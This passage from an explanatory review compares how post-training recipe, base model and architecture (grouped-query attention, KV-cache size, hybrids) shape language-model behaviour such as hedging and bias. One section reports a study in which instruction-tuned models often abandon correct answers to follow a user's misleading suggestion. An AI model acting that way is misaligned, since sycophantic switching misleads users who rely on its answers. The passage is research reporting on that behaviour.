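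Murthy and colleagues attribute the persistent difference to the base model and its pretraining data. But both of their starting models were instruction-tuned, so they already reflected Alibaba's and Meta's own recipes. The additional training was also short, with one pass of SFT and one of preference optimisation. This makes the experiment weaker evidence that pretraining matters more than a full recipe. It better supports the claim that a short round of further training does not erase a model's earlier training.

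The amount of later training can change the result. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data. When ranking one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, the Llama versions ranked words about achievement and freedom higher, while the Gemma versions ranked words about love and relationships higher. The same difference appeared in the original pretrained models.

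With 13,000 preference pairs, the gap remained wide. In the researchers' own experiments, roughly 100,000 pairs removed most of it, but a comparison with Qwen still showed a gap at that size. The base model would therefore appear more influential in a study that stopped at 13,000 pairs than in one that continued to 100,000, even with the same bases and data source.

### Four recipes on one base model

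*Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of Llama 3.1 8B, all trained from the same base. One is Meta's Instruct model. Two are checkpoints from *Tulu 3* (2024), one saved after DPO and the other after the later RLVR stage. The fourth is R1-Distill, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base on R1's data.

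Each exchange started with a post from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents. One model replied to the post, and a second model replied to both. The 100,000 posts and sixteen pairings produced 1.6 million exchanges. A reply counted as hedged if its final paragraph contained at least one of 18 phrases, such as "perhaps", "might" or "not sure".

The table gives the percentage of second replies that hedged.

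| First reply by | Meta Instruct replies | Tülu DPO replies | Tülu RLVR replies | R1-Distill replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Instruct | 40 | 28 | 29 | 20 |
| Tülu DPO | 34 | 21 | 21 | 16 |
| Tülu RLVR | 35 | 24 | 23 | 16 |
| R1-Distill | 40 | 20 | 22 | 34 |
| Average | 37 | 23 | 24 | 22 |

Adding RLVR to Tülu hardly changed its hedging. With the same partner, the versions with and without RLVR never differed by more than 2 points. Because they are a matched pair, this is fairly direct evidence about this RLVR stage, which came after SFT and DPO had already shaped the model's style.

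Changing the whole recipe had a much larger effect. Meta's version hedged about 14 points more often than Tülu DPO, although both started from the same base model. Meta and the Allen Institute used different SFT examples, preference data and training settings, so the comparison doesn't show which of these caused the difference.

### What the 18-point headline measures

Zhang and colleagues instead emphasise that R1-Distill hedged in 34% of replies to another copy of itself but only 16% of replies to a Tülu model, a difference of 18.2 points before rounding. The largest hedging gap they found between families in a controlled comparison of four models was 7.5 points.

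The 18 points measure how much one model's rate of hedging changes with its partner, not how much R1 distillation changed its usual rate. The other three models varied by only 6 to 8 points across partners. The averages are better evidence about behavioural profiles. About two-thirds of the variation among the sixteen rates follows the replying model's recipe, only about an eighth follows its partner's, and the rest depends on the particular pairing.

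Another problem with the comparison between families is that it changes the base model and the recipe together. It uses instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from Qwen, Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek. Zhang and colleagues say that this removes size and recipe as confounds, but each company used its own data and procedure for instruction tuning. No comparison in the study changes the base model alone.

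Changing both had less effect than changing only the recipe, probably because R1 distillation is a more unusual recipe than any of those four. Zhang and colleagues found the same dependence when they compared groups of three models by how much their first replies differed in hedging, challenging and correcting. On a measure where 0 means identical behaviour, a group from three families scored 0.034. Three versions of Llama with different recipes scored 0.251 when one of them was R1-Distill, but only 0.005, less than the group from three families, when Tülu RLVR replaced it.

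### Two ways of scoring the same replies

R1-Distill writes out its reasoning before it answers, so its hedging rate depends on which part of the reply the researchers count. The table shows hedging rates under the two scoring methods, averaged over partners.

| Model replying | Final paragraph only (%) | Full reply (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Instruct | 37.6 | 40.2 |
| Tülu DPO | 24.0 | 32.4 |
| Tülu RLVR | 24.2 | 28.9 |
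| R1-Distill | 22.2 | 93.3 |

R1-Distill hedged least by one method and most by the other. Zhang and colleagues prefer to measure hedging in the final paragraph because it should contain the conclusion that another agent would see. But they limited replies to 300 tokens, which is short for a model that reasons before it answers, so some of R1-Distill's final paragraphs may be unfinished reasoning. That could also affect the headline result.

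Whether full replies or only final paragraphs are scored matters especially for first replies, which no partner has influenced. The largest difference between recipes was 76.5 points for full replies and 19.5 for final paragraphs. The largest difference between families was 23.4 points, but the paper doesn't make clear which scoring method produced this figure. Its table is labeled as final-paragraph scores but also includes the 76.5, which is for full replies. If the 23.4 is for final paragraphs, families differed slightly more than recipes did. If it is for full replies, recipes differed far more, though largely because R1-Distill's reasoning was included.

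The 18.2-point difference doesn't have this ambiguity, because it is based on final paragraphs throughout. When the researchers instead told every model to act as a "thoughtful skeptic", R1-Distill's rate still varied by 14.8 points across partners.

### How well the word list detects hedging

To check the word list, Zhang and colleagues had another language model, Qwen2.5 14B Instruct, label a sample of replies. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

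κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. For hedging, κ was 0.70 in the comparison of four families but only 0.38 in the Llama experiment. The larger effect therefore comes from the data with the less reliable measurements.

The list matches strings of letters rather than whole words, so it would wrongly count "AI thinks" as "I think", and a forum for AI agents may contain many such phrases. Comparing replies to the same posts removes errors that affect every condition equally, but not errors that are more common with one recipe or partner, for instance if two R1-Distill models tend to discuss what an AI thinks.

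The researchers also removed the ten phrases whose use varied most between families. The largest difference in their wider comparison of recipes fell from 10.4 to 6.5 points, and the largest difference between families fell from 7.5 to 4.6, so the ratio stayed at 1.4. This suggests that the ratio doesn't depend on those ten phrases, but the phrases that vary most between families may not be the ones that vary most between recipes.

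A second experiment, with Qwen, did not reproduce the main result of the first. R1-Distill's Qwen version hedged in 19 to 20% of replies regardless of its partner. Agreement with the judge was only 0.14 in this experiment, so a real effect could have gone undetected. The two Qwen models also had different bases. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek built its version from Qwen2.5-Math 7B, while Alibaba's Instruct model came from the ordinary Qwen2.5 7B.

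### Different behaviours can have different origins

The two studies conflict less when we consider that they measured different behaviors. Itzhak and colleagues measured whether irrelevant details change a model's decision, while Zhang and colleagues counted qualifying phrases. SFT examples contain many qualifying phrases but few irrelevant details like the 74%, so the recipe may well control how often a model uses those phrases, while the base model has more influence on its decisions.

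In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) found such a split within a single model. They asked Olmo 3 7B to make 4,442 arbitrary choices, such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", 30 times each. They then placed each choice in 30 everyday situations, for example by asking which butterfly should go on a birthday invitation. They called a strong preference deep if the model kept giving the same answer in these situations, as it did with "Monarch", and shallow if it did not.

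| Training stage | Deep preferences (% of prompts) | Shallow preferences (% of prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| After SFT | 10.8 | 25.0 |
| After RLVR | 12.6 | 38.9 |

Post-training greatly increased the number of preferences that depended on wording but hardly changed the number that did not. The answers themselves could have changed even where the totals were similar, so Vo and colleagues also compared individual choices. After SFT, the most stable preferences matched the base model's favourite answer 62% of the time, compared with 21% for the least stable. The base model therefore predicts many of the most stable preferences, though far from all of them.

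Social stereotypes seem to follow the pretraining pattern too. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports that these biases appear early in pretraining and level off through the later stages.

For other biases, the evidence points the opposite way. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as a user who says "I've grown to believe that C is the answer". It counted cases where a model answered correctly without the cue but switched to the suggested answer with it. Llama 3.1 8B switched 11 times as a base model and about 5,950 times after instruction tuning. In four of the five model families, the base model switched less than 5% as often as the tuned version.

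These are counts rather than rates, and a base model that answered fewer of the original questions correctly had fewer chances to switch. The base models also received prompts in a format designed for chat models, which may have made them less responsive to the cues. Qwen2.5 was the exception: its base version switched 5,580 times and its tuned version about 3,680 times. Its pretraining included text generated by instruction-tuned Qwen models, which Gupta and colleagues mention as a possible reason.

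Anchoring and following a user's wrong suggestion could both reasonably count as cognitive biases. A general claim that "biases come from pretraining" therefore depends on which biases the researchers tested.

### Why shares of variation depend on the models compared

The relative importance of recipe and base depends on how different the chosen recipes and bases are, even for a single behaviour. Itzhak and colleagues used two instruction datasets and two very different bases. Zhang and colleagues included a recipe that changes a model's whole way of answering. They kept the base constant in their main experiment, so it could not explain any of the variation in those results.

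Suppose that half the models in a study use each of two recipes, half of each group use each of two bases, and the effects simply add. If the recipes differ by R points and the bases by B points, they contribute R²/4 and B²/4 to the variance. The recipe's share is

R² / (R² + B²).

The recipe gaps in the next table come from the average hedging rates in the Llama experiment. The base gaps are invented, because that experiment did not measure any.

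| Recipes compared | Gap between recipes (points) | Gap between bases (points) | Recipe's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu DPO and Tülu RLVR | 0.5 | 5 | 1% |
| Tülu DPO and Meta Instruct | 14 | 5 | 89% |
| Tülu DPO and Meta Instruct | 14 | 20 | 33% |
| Tülu DPO and Meta Instruct | 14 | 0 (one base) | 100% |

Replacing Tülu's recipe with Meta's has a 14-point effect in each of the last three rows, but the recipe's share of the variance ranges from 33% to 100%. That share also depends on the proportion of models that use each recipe. If only one model in ten used Meta's, the recipe would contribute 0.1 × 0.9 × R² to the variance instead of R²/4, and its share with a 5-point base gap would fall from 89% to 74%.

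"Recipe matters more than base" therefore describes a particular set of models. A result such as "Meta's recipe produced 14 points more hedging than Tülu DPO's on Llama 3.1 8B" does not depend on which other models were in the study, though it may not hold on another base. To compare the two factors fairly, researchers could apply the same four recipes to several base models, with more than one seed for each combination, and measure both hedging and cognitive biases in every resulting model.

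## Whether grouped-query attention and other architectural choices matter

The cross-tuning experiments treated the base model as one factor, but base models from different companies differ in both pretraining data and architecture. The architecture is the design of the network, including the number of layers and how information passes between tokens. People who attribute similarities between models to architecture often mean grouped-query attention (GQA).

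### Heads, keys, values and the cache

Most language models are transformers, networks whose layers each contain an attention step that lets a token draw on the tokens before it. Several attention heads carry out this step in parallel. Each head multiplies a token's representation x by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

q = W_q x, k = W_k x, v = W_v x.

To update token i, the head compares that token's query with the key of every token j up to and including i. It turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values:

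outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, where aᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

and d is the length of the vectors. In "Anna phoned her brother before she left", one head might give most of its weight for "she" to "Anna".

Each time a language model generates a token, it uses the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which it stores in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. Zadouri, Strauss and Dao (2025) explain in *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* that loading a large cache from memory takes much longer than computing with it. A smaller cache therefore makes a model faster and cheaper to run.

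Four designs store different amounts:

- In multi-head attention (MHA), every head has its own keys and values.
- In multi-query attention (MQA), which Shazeer proposed in *Fast Transformer Decoding* (2019), all the query heads in a layer share one set.
- In GQA, each group of query heads shares one set.
- In multi-head latent attention (MLA), DeepSeek's design, the model stores one short compressed vector per token and reconstructs separate keys and values for each head from it.

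For the first three, the memory needed per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × dimension × bytes per number,

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, 32 query heads, 8 key-value heads and a dimension of 128, and usually stores each number in two bytes. That gives 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB per token. Without sharing, there would be 32 key-value heads and the total would be 512 KiB.

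The table also shows what the same model would need with the other designs. The MLA row assumes 576 stored numbers per layer, as in the largest MLA model that Zadouri and colleagues trained.

| Design | Memory per token | Memory for 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MHA | 512 KiB | 64 GiB |
| GQA, 8 key-value heads (the actual model) | 128 KiB | 16 GiB |
| MLA | 36 KiB | 4.5 GiB |
| MQA | 16 KiB | 2 GiB |

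With multi-head attention, one conversation of the maximum length would not fit on an 80 GB chip alongside the model's roughly 16 GB of weights.

### What sharing keys and values could change

A programmer could turn Llama 3.1 8B into an MHA model by giving each query head its own copy of its group's key and value matrices. The new model would produce the same text, apart from rounding errors, but would need a key-value cache four times as large. MHA models can therefore behave in any way that GQA models can.

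Grouped-query attention can only restrict what a model learns in training. The query heads in a group share the same keys and values, though they can still weight tokens differently because their queries differ. This sharing might reduce accuracy somewhat, but there is no obvious reason it would make a model hedge more or favor one side on immigration.

The experiment that introduced GQA was about speed. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) took Google's T5 XXL, an MHA model, and divided its heads into eight groups. Within each group, they averaged the heads' key matrices and, separately, their value matrices. They continued pretraining for 5% of the original steps, then fine-tuned the models on summarisation, translation and question answering.

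| Model | Average quality score | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|
| T5 XXL with MHA | 47.2 | 1.51 |
| T5 XXL with GQA | 47.1 | 0.28 |
| T5 XXL with MQA | 46.6 | 0.24 |
| T5 Large (a smaller model) with MHA | 46.0 | 0.37 |

Grouped-query attention (GQA) kept almost all the quality of multi-head attention and was more than five times as fast. Ainslie and colleagues did not train a GQA model of the same size from scratch for comparison. They also call their summarisation score, which counts words shared with a reference summary, a flawed measure. The experiment doesn't show whether GQA affects style, because each model was trained on the same examples for each task before it was tested.

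### Models trained on the same data with different designs

Zadouri and colleagues trained each design from scratch on one set of educational web pages, FineWeb-Edu, using models of up to 1.47 billion parameters. For the two largest model sizes, the table gives perplexity on unseen pages from that set (lower is better) and average accuracy on seven benchmarks. They did not report results for MQA at the largest size.

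| Design | Perplexity, 876M | Accuracy, 876M (%) | Perplexity, 1.47B | Accuracy, 1.47B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHA | 11.50 | 56.0 | 10.31 | 60.1 |
| GQA, 4 key-value heads | 11.34 | 56.9 | 10.20 | 60.2 |
| MQA | 11.41 | 56.4 | – | – |
| MLA | 11.36 | 56.7 | 10.26 | 59.1 |

At 1.47 billion parameters, models with MHA and GQA differ in perplexity by about 1%. As a rough comparison, when Mansour and Heckel trained a small model on a different web dataset, its perplexity on C4 text rose by 35%, from 30.5 to 41.2.

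Even the ranking of the designs is unsettled. In an article on the architectures of open models, last updated in April 2026, Sebastian Raschka points to DeepSeek's own tests, in which GQA did worse than MHA and MLA did better than both. But in the table, GQA is slightly ahead of MHA at both sizes, and MLA has the lowest accuracy at the larger size.

Zadouri and colleagues measured only perplexity and accuracy. No one appears to have run a controlled experiment on whether GQA changes a model's style, stated values or biases.

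The closest study, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025), examines much larger architectural differences. It compares a transformer with Mamba and RWKV, which have no attention of this kind. Instead of storing keys and values for every token, they carry forward a summary of fixed size. The researchers trained six copies of each of the three designs, with 130 to 169 million parameters, on the same text in the same order and with the same tokenizer. They then recorded the probability that each model gave to tens of thousands of words in unfamiliar sentences.

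From the 80th training step onwards, the logarithms of these probabilities correlated at 0.93 or higher between any two models, even those with different architectures. If replacing attention altogether changes predictions so little, sharing some keys and values seems unlikely to change them much.

But a correlation of 0.93 is easier to reach than it sounds. Any two competent models will give "the" a high probability and "trombone" a low one. Michaelov and colleagues found that word frequency, common word sequences and similarity to the context explained at least half of the variation in each model's predictions for nearly all of training. A consistent preference for "however" over "but" would hardly affect the correlation, though a classifier could use it to tell the models apart. The models were also tiny, were trained on only about 2 billion tokens, and had no post-training.

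### Why a shared feature explains so little

According to Raschka, grouped-query attention has become the standard replacement for multi-head attention. Llama 4, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Mistral Small 3.1 all use it, so it can't explain why one of them hedges more than another.

Models differ in how many query heads share each set of keys and values. *QiMeng-Attention* (2025) lists 64 query heads and 8 key-value heads for Qwen2.5 72B, and 128 and 8 for Llama 3.1 405B, so each set serves 8 query heads in the Qwen model and 16 in the Llama model. The two models also differ in size, data and recipe, so comparing them would not show whether this ratio affects behaviour.

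You also can't tell which design a model has from its family name. Llama 2 7B has as many key-value heads as query heads, so it doesn't use GQA, although *Chain-of-Interaction* introduces Llama 2 as a model that does. The first OLMo 2 models used MHA, but the 32-billion-parameter version released three months later used GQA.

Another problem with using GQA to explain why models are alike is that models without it are alike too. DeepSeek-V3 uses MLA instead, yet Jiang and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.81 between its replies and GPT-4o's, near the top of the range they found between models. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's attention design, but the two models cannot have GQA in common.

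Models with GQA tend to be newer than models without it, because the design dates from 2023, and newer models have learned from a web that contains more chatbot text. Many also descend from the same few sets of weights, which is the main reason the "same architecture" effect that Kim and colleagues estimated is hard to interpret. Separating the effect of GQA from the effects of period and ancestry would require recent, unrelated models without GQA, and there are few of those.

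*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) uses similar reasoning to argue that shared data makes models alike. It tested models from four families on facts about 300 writing systems, such as the direction of the script, and found nearly the same errors in all four. It argues that the web must be the source, because the models differ in architecture, company and training but all learn from the same web. The result is good evidence that these errors don't depend on one architecture, but it doesn't show that the web is the source, because the models may also have learned from one another's outputs.

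### Likeness inside the network

Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues also compared models' internal representations in the 2026 version of *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*. They gave 7,700 artificial sentences to 43 models from ten families, including transformers, Mamba models and RWKV models. For each layer, they estimated how much each of twelve linguistic features, such as the type of relative clause, accounted for the distances between the model's representations of the sentences. These estimates formed a profile of each model, and the researchers tested which facts about two models predicted similar profiles.

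Release date was the best predictor, followed by model family. Size, depth and the amount of training data mattered less, and the class of architecture added little. In one comparison, a layer of the transformer Pythia 6.9B was most like a layer of a Mamba model and least like one from Qwen3 4B, which is also a transformer.

This doesn't rule out an effect of GQA, however. Jalouzot and colleagues used release date as a proxy for many choices that changed together over the years, which they say include the type of attention. Their architecture classes only separate transformers from the other two designs. The example also has a simpler explanation, since Pythia and the original Mamba models were trained on the same corpus, the Pile.

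Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) used that shared corpus in *Towards Universality*. They broke down the internal activity of a small Pythia and a small Mamba into thousands of features, each active on certain kinds of text, and found the Mamba feature that correlated best with each Pythia feature. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models with different random seeds, so changing the architecture made little more difference than changing the seed. The closest matches were mostly simple features, such as those for a single word or punctuation mark.

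Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) found a much clearer effect of architecture in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*. They ran 67 models on the same documents and summarised each model's attention in two ways. The first is each head's share of the model's total attention, grouped by depth in the network. The second is how much attention each word of the document receives from all the heads together.

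| Models compared | Share of each head | Attention to each word |
|---|---|---|
| A base model and its instruction-tuned version | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Same architecture, different developers | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Different architectures | 0.37 | – |
| Different developers, data and tokenizers | – | 0.76 |

(The figures are rank correlations. The first row of the head column also includes vision models and the language models they were built from.)

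Architecture is strongly related to where in the network attention occurs, but barely related to which words receive it. The gap between 0.79 and 0.76 is smaller than the ordinary spread among pairs of the same kind. "Architecture" here means a model's whole design, not just grouped-query attention.

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*. They combined the attention of all heads and layers into one map per text, and trained an image classifier to recognise each text from the maps of some models. For Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, the classifier recognised 50 to 92% of the same texts from the maps of a model not used in its training. Older models such as BERT, which predate GQA, also produced similar maps.

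Maiorca and colleagues offer a reason by proving that if two models make nearly the same predictions, and still do when any one input word changes slightly, each input word must have a similar influence on both models' outputs. The proof assumes, among other things, that the models respond smoothly to small changes. Attention to a word approximates its influence fairly well, so two models that both predict English well should rely on the same words, whatever their design. Mamba and RWKV models, which have no attention heads, fit the same pattern.

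### Why likeness inside need not show in the text

Two networks can differ inside and still write exactly the same text. An attention layer multiplies each head's value, W_v x, by an output matrix W_o. Take any invertible matrix R, and replace W_v with RW_v and W_o with W_oR⁻¹. The result is

W_oR⁻¹RW_v x = W_oW_v x.

Every stored value has changed, and the output has not.

Models can also have similar attention profiles but produce different text. A base model and its instruction-tuned version have almost identical profiles, yet Sun and colleagues' classifier told the outputs of one such pair apart with 96.8% accuracy. The profiles record only which words a model draws on, so they can miss differences in how it uses them. Small differences in the final probabilities can also change the text. If one model gives "However" 51% and "But" 49%, and another gives the reverse, a program that always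 picks the most likely word will start the sentence with "However" for the first model and "But" for the second.

The 0.82 that Maiorca and colleagues found within an architecture is therefore no evidence that those models hedge alike or share opinions, which would have to be measured separately.

### Where architecture could matter more

Architecture could plausibly affect behavior through recall over long texts. In Gemma 3, five of every six layers use a sliding window, where each token can attend directly only to about the last thousand tokens. If a user asks for formal answers and then pastes in a 20,000-token report, only the remaining layers can access the request directly from the end of the conversation. If the model failed to use that request, its tone would change for reasons unrelated to its training recipe. However, Raschka reports that Google's own tests found the windows had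 little effect on performance.

GQA could have this kind of indirect effect through cost. A company that can't afford a large cache may shorten conversations or delete part of the cache. Maiorca and colleagues tested several ways of choosing what to delete. On a test of using information in long texts, Llama 3.1 8B scored 95.7 with its full cache. With a sixteenth of the cache, it scored between 15.2 and 74.2, depending on the method. A user who noticed the model forgetting more might blame its training when the cause was the provider's software.

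Hybrid models combine attention with layers that carry a running summary of the preceding text, like those in Mamba and RWKV. The Allen Institute built Olmo Hybrid 7B with nearly the same data, tokenizer and recipe as Olmo 3 7B. In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) compared the probabilities that the two models gave to each token of existing texts. On average, the hybrid gave the correct token a probability about 3.9% higher for content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 2.4% higher for function words, such as "of" and "the". Its advantage almost vanished where the text repeated an earlier passage.

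In artificial tests, the hybrid was better at remembering which person had which role or property, and the transformer was better at closing brackets. Differences like these could affect a model's typical errors, such as how often it confuses two characters in a long story, but Li and Merrill did not examine text that the models wrote themselves. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports that the hybrid learned faster, reaching the transformer's accuracy on MMLU with significantly fewer training tokens. After equal training, a difference in errors might therefore reflect the hybrid's greater ability rather than a different way of behaving.

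In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router network sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. The extra parameters can store more knowledge without more computation per token, which might reduce factual errors. But Kim and colleagues found no significant link between this design and the errors that models share.

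Tokenizers could matter for more mundane reasons. If one tokenizer splits a Finnish word into two pieces and another into five, a 300-token limit allows much less Finnish in the second model, and its answers may look terse or unfinished. Spelling and letter-counting errors may also differ, because a model doesn't receive the letters inside a token separately. None of the comparisons above isolates the tokenizer's effect. Michaelov and colleagues gave all their models the same tokenizer to keep that effect out of the results.

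### An experiment that would isolate GQA

A direct test would go as follows:

1. Pretrain models that differ only in the number of key-value heads, for example 32, 8 and 1, on the same text in the same order.
2. Train several copies of each with different random seeds.
3. Give all of them the same post-training, with the same examples and preference pairs.
4. Measure hedging, word choice, stances, cognitive biases and typical errors, on both short and long prompts.
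5. Compare the differences between designs with the differences between seeds.

Comparing grouped-query attention (GQA) with standard multi-head attention (MHA) is difficult because sharing keys and values across query heads also removes parameters. In a model of Llama 3.1 8B's shape, each layer's key and value matrices have 4,096 × 1,024 entries each with GQA and 4,096 × 4,096 without it. Over 32 layers, the difference is 2 × 4,096 × 3,072 × 32, or about 0.8 billion parameters, a tenth of the model. The experiment would need two MHA versions, one that is larger and one with other layers made narrower to compensate.

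It would also need many runs. If hedging varied between seeds by the 3 percentage points assumed earlier, each design would need 18 runs to reduce the standard error of the difference between the two to 1 point.

Converting existing models would take less compute than training new ones from scratch. A researcher could take a finished MHA base model, convert one copy to GQA by Ainslie and colleagues' method, and give it the extra 5% of pretraining. A second copy would get the same extra pretraining without the conversion, a control that their main comparison lacked. Both copies would then go through the same post-training. *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) and *MLAfication* (2026) describe ways to convert existing models to MLA, so the same test could cover DeepSeek's design. But a converted model has already learned most of its behaviour under the old design. Even if conversion didn't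 change that behaviour, GQA might still affect models trained with it from the start.
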